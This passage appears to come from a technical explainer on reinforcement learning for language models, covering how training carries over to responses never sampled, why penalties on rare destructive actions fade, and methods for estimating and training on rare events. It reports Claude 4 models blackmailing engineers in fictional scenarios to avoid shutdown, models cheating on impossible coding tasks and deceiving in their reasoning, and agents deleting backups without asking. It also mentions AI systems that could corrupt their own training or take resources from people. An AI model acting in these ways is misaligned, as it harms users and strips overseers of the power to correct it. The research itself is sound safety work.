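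Shang and colleagues argue that a response whose reward is below the policy's starting average will generally not gain probability. The argument requires that the features agree reasonably well with the rewards, so that a bad response doesn't closely resemble the good ones. The third row does not meet that condition.

A neural network has no fixed feature vectors, but similar reasoning applies to small updates. A response's gradient, the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely, takes the place of its feature vector. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) works out how one step of group-based training changes the probability of a response outside the group. Each sampled response contributes its advantage times the alignment between its gradient and the unsampled response's gradient, and the unsampled response's reward doesn't appear in the sum.

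The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any alignment that an unsampled response has equally with every sample cancels out. Its probability rises only if it aligns more closely with the better samples than with the worse ones. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* assumes that alignment and advantage are uncorrelated, and concludes that training gives an unsampled response no systematic push toward higher reward. That assumption fails if correct answers tend to share a method, because an unsampled answer that uses the same method will align with the better samples and become more likely.

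*ExPO* (2025), a study of training on hard reasoning problems, argues that the gradient from one problem is unlikely to help much with another unless the questions and the reasoning are very similar. Its supporting calculation assumes that the policy's logits have orthogonal gradients, which rules out shared features. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much learning carries over in a real network.

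### When most prompts reject an answer

A response's probability on one prompt also depends on how the same response scores on other prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this in a case small enough to calculate exactly. Their policy, a transformer with about 100,000 weights, answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. The assumption of an accurate reward doesn't hold here, because the checker that supplies the reward was built to accept one particular wrong answer on each problem as well as the correct one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of flaws the same.

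Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the average over ten runs was 16%. The median was 11%, and one run ended at 56%, so with these settings training mostly failed to suppress the shared flaw but did not reliably increase it.

Li, Pandey and Chen then trained a second policy with separate parameters for each problem, starting from the same probabilities. In this policy, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference, so the effect came from the shared weights.

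If a wrong answer passes on only one of the 64 problems, the update lowers its probability whenever the policy gives it some probability on one of the other 63, and the shared weights carry part of that reduction to the problem where it passes. If the answer passes on all 64, every update raises its probability. Roughly, carry-over raises an answer's probability when the share of that probability on problems where it passes, weighted by gradient alignment, is larger than the policy's overall pass rate, and lowers it when the share is smaller. For example, if the share is 30%, carry-over raises the answer's probability while the policy's pass rate is 20% and lowers it once the pass rate goes above 30%.

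This rule is a simplification because it assumes that gradients align in the same direction across problems, and 13% of the alignments in the starting models were negative. The learning rate also mattered. At three times the learning rate in the main comparison, the share of wrong answers under the fully shared flaw rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The ranking was more stable, since sharing a wrong answer among more problems led to more wrong answers at 10 of the 11 combinations of algorithm and learning rate. Training diverged at the eleventh.

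The same mechanism would operate with an accurate reward model, although Li, Pandey and Chen did not test one. For example, telling a user to call an ambulance immediately is right in a few situations and wrong in most. Training would lower the probability of this advice on the many prompts where it is wrong, and some of that reduction would spread to the few prompts where it is right. The reward model would score the advice highly on those few prompts, but this can counteract the spread only if the policy still gives the advice on them.

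### A habit that reached an untried case

Learning carried over to an untried action in one run of the key-and-hammer puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. The policy never tried the right tool on one of the nine obstacles, but after training its probability of switching to that tool had risen by 93 percentage points.

Their explanation is that training reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails, which had worked on the other obstacles. The rest of their data fits this. Whether the run as a whole had learned to switch tools predicted improvement at a particular decision much better than how often the policy had tried the right tool there, which barely predicted it.

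The policy could carry a habit over to places where it hadn't practiced, but only if it had succeeded with that habit often enough elsewhere. Most runs had too few successes to learn the habit on any obstacle.

The habit was right for the untried obstacle because the researchers had built all nine obstacles on the same plan. If the other tool had flooded the room on this one obstacle, with a reward of −100, every reward in that run would have been unchanged because the policy never tried it there. The probability would still have risen by 93 points.

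### From health conversations to other subjects

The puzzles are tiny, but researchers at OpenAI have found carry-over in much larger models. Earlier studies had shown that a model trained on a narrow form of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can begin to deceive users and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether good behavior spreads in the same way.

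One experiment compared two models that received the same amount of reinforcement learning. For 95% of the training, both models used the same data. For the other 5%, one model trained on ordinary data and the other on conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The experiment then tested both models on subjects other than health.

The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests, by 11 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the improvements and one of the declines were statistically significant. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means better behavior, the model's score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On a test of deception in its written reasoning, the score rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Its score on a test of general misalignment improved from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could be chance.

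In a second experiment, the 5% covered many subjects but left out health and science. That model still improved on health tests, including some with grading criteria written by physicians. A third model, with data from all the subjects, improved on 44 of 53 independent tests and got significantly worse on 3.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on one subject changes behavior on others, but weaker evidence about behavior that the policy almost never produces. The comparison model already behaved well some of the time on each test with reported scores, so carry-over increased the frequency of behavior the model already produced. A correction with a probability of one in ten million might not become more frequent in the same way. Scores on a few tests declined significantly, so carry-over can also make behavior worse. The researchers could not tell from the rewards on the health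 conversations which tests would get worse, and found out by running them.

### Good behavior that stayed in familiar settings

Other alignment training has carried over badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. The paper concluded that the good behavior from those chats did not carry over well enough to scenarios where the model acted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on expectations from its pretraining text in those scenarios, and that text includes plenty of science fiction about AI.

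Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it is quicker to try. Reinforcement learning with the same prompts and suitable rewards reportedly produced similar effects. The evidence is therefore relevant to how the effects of training spread through shared weights, but the supervised fine-tuning results don't directly measure on-policy training.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, each with a response in which the model declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% with responses in which the model also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of such responses.

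In one training dataset, which was quite different from the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misbehavior in a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

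So surface similarity between the training data and the test predicted poorly how well the training would generalize. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught the reasons for a choice as well as the choice. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the misbehavior rate on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

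One of their experiments did use reinforcement learning. They took training prompts in which a user makes a harmful request, kept the user's message unchanged, and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet its behavior in the fictional scenarios improved faster than with the plain chats, by a small but significant margin. The reward model was still judging responses to the same harmful requests, and the added context affected how far the training carried over to other situations.

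A model's earlier training also affects what carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave, before giving them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents determined which set the model extended to new situations. Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, because the rewards on sampled responses may fit several general habits, and the policy's existing weights affect which one training strengthens.

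Predicting which way carry-over will go is still a research problem. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's safety work needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The OpenAI results don't remove that need, because an average gain of 11 points on 19 tests is compatible with no improvement in many contexts, and the large gain on impossible coding tasks still left the score at 40%.

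### What would make carry-over trustworthy

Training carries over most safely to unsampled responses when the behavior that earned the reward on sampled responses also makes the unsampled ones good. The nine obstacles met this condition because the same habit solved all of them. The disk-cleaning example did not, because the good response deleted the right files but also deleted files without asking, and training strengthened both behaviors.

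Developers can sometimes separate the two by adding prompts in which the agent can't tell who owns the files, so that asking first earns the higher reward. If the policy sometimes asks and sometimes deletes on those prompts, the reward model will score the two responses differently, and the updates will weaken the habit of acting without asking. The destructive response would then lose some of the probability it gets from resembling the good one. For this to work, the developers have to suspect that the policy might learn the wrong feature, and the policy has to produce both kinds of response on the new prompts.

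Even when the structure looks right, someone has to check the result with a test that training didn't optimize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents optimized scores on public safety benchmarks. The researchers then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held up in all three. These failures already have tests, however, and the method gives no comparable assurance about a failure that has none.

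Improbable responses rarely appear in tests that sample from the model, just as they rarely appear in training. In the third row of the table, the probability of deleting the backups rises from 1 to 2.5 in a million, and a tester would need millions of samples to notice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating probabilities directly from the model, which works for any piece of text. A developer can write out a destructive response and compute its probability before and after training without ever sampling it. But each calculation covers only one exact wording, and the same action can be worded in far more ways than anyone could write out.

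## Rare actions with severe consequences

If a policy deletes a user's backups once in a million runs, tests that sample from it will rarely catch the action, and training will rarely correct it. That rate would be acceptable for most mistakes, such as a clumsy sentence, but not for an action that does lasting damage even if it happens once. Such actions are the hardest case for on-policy training because, even with an accurate reward model, each penalty makes the action rarer, which leaves training fewer chances to penalize it again.

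### Why punishment fades as it works

The expected push on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, p × A. When one logit moves slightly and the others stay put, softmax changes that response's probability by about p times the movement, as long as p is small. For a punished response, whose advantage is negative, this gives

change in p per unit of training time = −|A| × p²

The first factor of p appears because the policy samples the rare response with probability p. The second appears because shifting a logit changes a probability in proportion to its current value.

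The equation is easier to solve for 1/p. By the chain rule, 1/p changes at −1/p² times the rate at which p changes, so the p² cancels and 1/p grows by |A| in every unit of training time. Starting from a probability p₀,

1/p = 1/p₀ + |A| × t

This assumes that the policy has settled on many other responses of about equal quality, so that none of their logits moves much. If there is only one alternative, its logit rises as fast as the punished response's logit falls, and the last term becomes 2|A|t. While the policy is still learning other things, a rare response also loses probability to responses whose probability is rising, as in the three-response example. This stops once the policy settles.

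The table shows the results for a response that starts with a probability of 1% and has an advantage of −1. Training samples one response per update with a learning rate of 0.1, so ten samples make one unit of training time.

| Probability of the punished response | Draws needed | Times the policy has produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 | 46 |
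| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 92 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 161 |

Each time the policy produces the response, the update cuts its probability by about 10%, so 23 occurrences cut it to a tenth. The next 23 cut it tenfold again but take ten times as many draws. In the lower rows, halving the probability again takes about as many draws as the run has used so far.

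*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves a general version of this slowdown. For any rewards between 0 and 1, with exact gradients and a learning rate of at most 1, the policy's average reward eventually falls short of the best possible by at least Δ²/(6t), where t is the number of updates and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. So the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/t.

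An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow when a response is rare. The proof guarantees only that each update shrinks the remaining error by a fraction equal to the bonus weight times the learning rate times the probability of the rarest response. With a weight of 0.05, a learning rate of 1 and a rarest response with probability one in a million, that fraction is five parts in 100 million, so halving the error could take about 14 million updates. The policy also converges to a target that still gives the bad response some probability.

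Reward, unlike punishment, speeds up learning as it goes, because each success makes the response more likely to be sampled again. Suppose a good response starts at 1% and gets a reward of 1, while its many competitors all get 0, with no mediocre response among them to slow its growth. It needs about 51 units of training time to reach 2%, and about 57 more to go from 2% to 50%. In the same 108 units, a response that starts at 1% with an advantage of −1 falls only to 0.48%.

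### Why a harsher penalty doesn't make up for rarity

In the formula, |A| multiplies t, so a penalty 1,000 times as harsh has the same effect as 1,000 times as much training. In theory, then, designers could make up for an action's rarity by penalizing it more harshly.

When a response is rare, sampling can make a large penalty much less effective than its expected update predicts. Suppose a response starts with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of −1,000, and the run draws 100,000 samples at a learning rate of 0.1. If every update equaled its expected value, the response's probability would fall by 91%. But in about 90% of runs, the policy never draws the response, so the penalty has no effect. In most of the others, the policy draws it once, and that one update lowers its logit by 100, which all but eliminates it. Averaged over runs, the probability falls by only about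 10%, because the penalty is rarely applied and is far larger than necessary when it is.

A very large update would disrupt the policy's other outputs, because the same weights produce them all. Training programs therefore limit how far one batch can move the policy, and the cap in PPO and GRPO applies however bad the score was. Standard GRPO also normalizes scores within each group, which removes the size of a lone bad score. If seven responses in a group of eight score 0 and the eighth is destructive, the destructive one gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether its score was −1 or −1,000.

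Scores usually have limits too. An automatic check returns 0 or 1, and developers may clip a learned reward model's scores to a fixed range to keep training stable. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and the designers consider wiping a database 10,000 times as bad as giving a poor answer instead of a good one. To keep that proportion, they would have to score good and poor answers only 0.0002 apart. In the earlier case of two responses at even odds, bringing the better one to 99% would then take about 270,000 units of training time, compared with 54 for a gap of 1. If they instead score ordinary answers far enough apart to train at a useful speed, the score for wiping the database can't be much worse than the score for a poor answer.

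The formula implies that p times |A|, the average score the policy still loses to the punished response, is always below 1/t. If scores had no limit, a more harmful action would end up proportionally rarer. When scores are clipped, the bound covers only the clipped score. After the ten million draws in the table, an action scored at −1 still lowers the policy's average score by about a millionth of a point per response. If the action really does 10,000 points of damage, the true loss is 0.01 points per response, the same as if one response in 100 contained a one-point mistake.

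### What a clean test leaves open

If a model gives a destructive response with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N samples is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is 3. A developer who has seen none in ten million samples can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 10 million. At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 300 destructive responses a day. To show that there would be fewer than one a day, the developer would need about three billion samples without a destructive response.

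A language model could realistically be used a billion times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times daily.

Training, like testing, can miss rare responses. In a run of ten million draws, a response with a probability of 3 in 10 million turns up about three times on average. At the learning rate in the table, three occurrences would cut its probability by about a quarter. In about one run out of 20, it would never turn up.

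OpenAI now tests models before release on conversations meant to resemble real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) checks the resulting estimates against rates in actual use. The estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content.

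The simulation helped most when behavior had changed between models. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the challenging prompts in all 4 categories and beat reusing the previous model's rate in 8 of 11. Where the rate had changed less, it beat the challenging prompts in only 2 of 5 categories and the previous model's rate in only 3 of 9. The simulation is useful for behavior common enough to count, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it loses resolution as events become rarer, as any direct sampling does.

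### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests put each question to a model once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five open models, without using jailbreaks. They first took each model's greedy answer, in which the model picks its most probable token at every position. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had a judge model grade them for harm.

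| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had gone through safety fine-tuning. Their developers used different procedures, so the results don't show that the harmful answers remained because training punished them less often as they became rarer, though they are consistent with training that makes an answer rare without eliminating it. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

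The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would cause it to mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer. The judge marked 17.9% of requests for Olmo, which suggests a much lower false alarm rate, at least on answers like Olmo's. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have produced a higher percentage. Angell and colleagues list the judge's errors among the study's limitations, along with the possibility that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that a judge fails to recognize.

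Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy produces a harmful answer 2% of the time and the original produces it two times in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

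The researchers used a method that takes less compute than plain sampling to test how much wording matters. Another model rephrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 alternatives. Qwen's estimate rose from exactly zero to 14%. The lowest figures are too small to check by plain sampling, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the altered copy of the model used for the estimate missed the ways the original could fail. The highest figures can be checked, and plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers.

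### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Wording varies so much in real use that the most dangerous prompt a model will ever receive is unlikely to be in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous that prompt will be.

For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model shows the unwanted behavior, even if it never does so in the test. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and in their data its negative logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

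For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior with probability e^−16, about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 with probability e^−12, about one in 160,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of e^−9, about one in 8,000, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 850.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that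 fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

In most of these experiments, the behavior was one fixed sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling. A real disclosure could be worded in many ways. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key word. The method forecast whether at least one prompt would produce such answers more than half the time, and it was correct in 75% of cases.

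Each forecast relies on ten prompts, so it depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues checked was about 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular chatbot's deployment would be far larger. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test. If users start giving an agent a new kind of job, such as managing backups, a forecast from older conversations doesn't apply.

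### Estimates down to one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. Plain sampling would take around 100 billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10%. Like Angell and colleagues, they sample from an altered copy of the model and reweight the results, but they build the copy without examples of the event.

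Such a copy may learn only one or two ways of producing the event. The estimate then leaves out the others and looks stable even though it is far too low. Yang and colleagues adjust the copy to make the event common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original.

Checking the estimates required events whose true probabilities could be found another way. Most of these events were the appearance of a chosen word in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. The model assigns every word a probability at every position, so each run helps estimate the word's probability even if the word never appears. The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

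Preparing each copy took 38,400 samples, and 128 more were then enough for a usable estimate. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Even with that wide margin, the estimates can distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion one. The method did less well when the event was three words appearing in any order. In the best such case, it needed 196 times fewer samples than plain sampling, or 11 times less computation when preparing the copy was included.

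An agent deleting a database is very different from a model producing an unwanted word, because the deletion can happen through many different sequences of commands. The method also needs a signal that the copy is getting closer to the event before the event occurs. A word's probability at each position can serve as that signal, but for a destructive plan the developers would have to find something comparable, such as the probability of the final delete command. Yang and colleagues say no benchmark yet combines realistic failures with true probabilities precise enough to check an estimate against.

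Liu and colleagues generate every response with the original model instead of the altered copy. Their program runs many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then continues more copies of the likelier ones and fewer of the rest, adjusting each one's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average. Developers can reuse the same samples if they change their definition of the event.

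The harm from misjudging the probability of a rare event depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, and the best choice changed with how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, a method that tended to guess too high could beat a more accurate one. Some methods return exactly zero for the rarest events, which common accuracy measures can't handle. A developer deciding whether to release an agent should probably prefer an estimator that errs on the high side.

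All of these probabilities also depend on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues make the prompt distribution an explicit part of the measurement and find that the same model's estimated risk varies substantially with it. They measure behavior that uses a lot of compute, such as endless repetition, and warn against treating the results as rates in actual use. A rate of three in ten million could mean a small chance of failure on every prompt or certain failure on three prompts in ten million. The second is much easier to train away if the developers can find the prompts.

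Accurately estimating the probability of a rare action doesn't make ordinary training reduce it any faster. Suppose ten million samples have reduced an action's probability to one in a million, and an estimator confirms that figure. Another ten million samples would reduce it only to about one in two million. The estimator is more useful for the failures it produces along the way, which developers can train on directly.

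### When retraining on actual mistakes is enough

Fading punishment is not much of a problem for ordinary mistakes. In the table, the policy produces the punished response about 92 times in ten million draws, and the count grows only logarithmically with training. If the response is a rude remark, 92 of them do little harm. The punishment fades only because the mistake is becoming rare, and it gets stronger if the mistake becomes common again.

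Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on learning rewards from people's comparisons, has made a more general argument of this kind. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and what counts is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Christiano argues that developers then don't need to foresee difficult situations, because they can train the system on the decisions it actually faces. When those decisions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total damage grows large.

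The formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, assuming good behavior afterward, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before training on earlier ones can take effect. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within some constant times

ρ × k × √T

The loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If the quality of each decision is measured exactly, the gap between the actual system and the aligned one is the sum of the gaps at each decision. Standard results on online learning, where a system trains on each case as it arrives, bound that sum if the training objective is convex, which means roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The objective isn't convex for neural networks, so Christiano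 offers the bound as a reasonable expectation that experiments could overturn.

Suppose a decision can do at most $10 of damage, retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, and the system makes ten billion decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound is $1 billion, or 10 cents per decision. If a single decision can do $10 million of damage, the bound becomes $100,000 per decision, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

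Christiano's argument assumes some random exploration and in effect compares the system with the best one that training can readily reach. If training can't find a better response, the comparison system won't produce it either, so the argument doesn't show that on-policy training will find good responses the policy never tries.

Disaster is still possible when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world where every large change takes thousands of small steps, but things still go badly because people can't tell what each step is doing. An accurate reward model would remove that problem by scoring each small step correctly.

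### When one decision matters

Retraining on actual mistakes fails when a single mistake does too much harm. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, a harmful action occurs once in a million requests, and a new round of training takes a week. The action will occur about 7,000 times before the new round finishes. If each occurrence causes a dollar's worth of annoyance, the total harm is $7,000, but if each destroys $100,000 worth of data, the total is $700 million. In both cases the 7,000 examples would probably be more than enough to correct the policy, but in the second case retraining comes too late to prevent the severe losses.

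The damage from an action can also prevent later training from correcting it. A setting is low-stakes only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources away from people. An action that did either would remove the means of training against it, so there might be no further round of training.

Developers can sometimes reduce the harm an action does without changing the policy. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a wrongful deletion takes an hour to undo, and ordinary retraining can correct the behavior. Requiring a person to approve irreversible commands has a similar effect. In the bound, both measures reduce ρ, while faster retraining reduces k. These safeguards work only for damage that developers have anticipated and can reverse or block.

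Destructive actions such as deleting files usually have to be corrected before deployment, in a sandbox, a sealed test environment where they harm nobody. Although developers never want the policy to take such an action in deployment, they want it to try the action often in the sandbox, because each attempt gives the reward model something to penalize. Ordinary on-policy training samples from the same policy that the developers intend to release, so the safer that policy becomes, the fewer destructive attempts it provides for training.

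## Ways to train on behavior the policy would not sample

In ordinary training, a response's expected contribution to the policy update is weighted by its probability times its advantage. For the reward model's score on a rare response to matter, developers have to replace that probability with a larger one. They can take responses from another source or change how the policy samples. Easier tasks, partial credit and more varied or adversarial prompts work differently, because they change what the policy has to do. Searching for high-scoring responses at run time uses the reward model without training the policy.

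### Responses from another source

The simplest remedy is to add the missing response to the training data. Suppose a person or a stronger model writes example answers to the user whose factual error the policy leaves uncorrected, and 10% of them politely correct it. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a response's logit by its share of the examples minus its probability under the policy. Here that is about 0.1, a million times the on-policy push.

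Plain imitation doesn't use the reward model's scores. Developers can have the reward model choose which demonstrations to keep, but this passes its judgment of each one to the policy only as a yes or no. Imitation also can't single out a response to penalize. Training on a demonstration of asking before deleting files lowers the probability of all other responses at the same rate, so it discourages deleting the backups no more than any other alternative.

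Direct preference optimization (DPO) can penalize. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. A version that uses scores follows from the KL-penalized optimum. At that optimum, β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals the response's reward minus a constant that is the same for every response. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes the constant:

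β log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − β log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

In Foster and colleagues' version, training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. If each response has its own logit, log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) is the difference between two logits, so the update isn't scaled by the responses' probabilities. A pair containing a one-in-a-million response moves that response's logit as much as a pair of common responses with the same reward gap would. In the earlier three-response example with β = 0.05, training on pairs that include the destructive response would lower its probability to about 6 × 10^−24, compared with 2.2 × 10^−7 after ordinary training.

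This works only if some pair includes the destructive response. If the base model writes the pairs, the response appears in about one pair in 500,000. Having the current policy write them doesn't solve the problem either. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that this version needs at least on the order of C or exp(1/β) scores, whichever is smaller, where C is the coverage coefficient and rewards are scaled to a range of 1.

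DPO isn't clearly better or worse than on-policy training on ordinary tasks. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on six combinations of model and task, and each did better on three. When they varied the amount of preference data, DPO did better than on-policy training with few labels and worse with many.

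Another method is replay, which stores the policy's earlier responses with their scores and trains on them again, so a score can keep influencing the policy after the policy stops producing that response. Replay can't supply a response that the policy never wrote, and old samples can harm training. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*, trained a small network to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. When the guesses came from a copy of the network 1,000 updates old, with no correction for the delay, the error rate stayed at 90%, the same as random guessing.

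The old copy of the network kept making mistakes that the newer network had almost stopped making. A penalty on a sampled response moves its logit by nearly the full advantage, however improbable the response is. The updates against these mistakes therefore outweighed the useful ones, even though fixing the mistakes added almost nothing to the average reward.

### Correct reweighting brings back the tiny push

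Importance sampling corrects for the source of the samples. Suppose the responses come from some distribution q, and the program multiplies the update from each one by p(y)/q(y). The average update is then

Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × A(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) A(y) ∇log p(y)

The q cancels, leaving the on-policy gradient. The blog post *Off-Policy RL* (2025) derives the same result. With a separate logit for each response, the expected push on z(y) is again p(y) × A(y) for any q that gives some probability to every response that p does.

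Reweighting draws from another source changes the noise in the total but not its average. Suppose the policy gives the destructive response a probability of one in a million, and the source writes it 10% of the time. In 100,000 on-policy draws, the response usually never appears. In 100,000 draws from the source, it appears about 10,000 times, each with a weight of 0.00001. Both totals average 0.1 times the advantage, but the standard deviation is about three times the average for the on-policy draws, compared with about 1% of the average for the reweighted draws.

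Correct reweighting can do no better than the exact on-policy gradient, which barely changes the probability of a rare response, as the three-response example showed. This is true of good responses too. If a stronger model always corrects the user's error and the policy does so one time in ten million, the correct weight on each demonstration is one ten-millionth. The policy learns from the demonstrations only because training omits that weight.

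To suppress a rare response quickly, developers have to leave the weight out and train on the response as if it were common. Its logit then falls at the rate q × |A|, and while its probability is small,

p = p₀ × exp(−q |A| t)

The 1/t slowdown of on-policy punishment disappears. In the earlier table, which used an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, lowering the response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion took about ten billion draws. When 10% of the samples show the response, it takes about 690.

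The unweighted update is this fast because it optimizes a different objective. For a fixed set of advantages, it follows the gradient of Σ q(y) A(y) log p(y), which depends on the logarithm of the probability. Lowering a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion therefore counts as much as lowering it from 10% to one in 10,000. To get the same update by maximizing average reward, the penalty would have to be multiplied by q/p, which is 100,000 when the response has a probability of one in a million and 100 million when it has a probability of one in a billion. Designers may well want this for an action that wipes a database, but the larger penalty is a decision about how bad the action is and does not come from the accurate reward model's score.

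#### What clipped weights do

Many programs limit importance weights because a few large ones can dominate a batch. A response of 500 tokens, each 5% likelier under the policy than under the source, would get a weight of about 40 billion. How a program limits the weights also determines what it does with a rare response. The table takes a response that the source writes 10% of the time and the policy writes one time in a million, with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2:

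| Rule | Weight on the update if the response is bad | Weight if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
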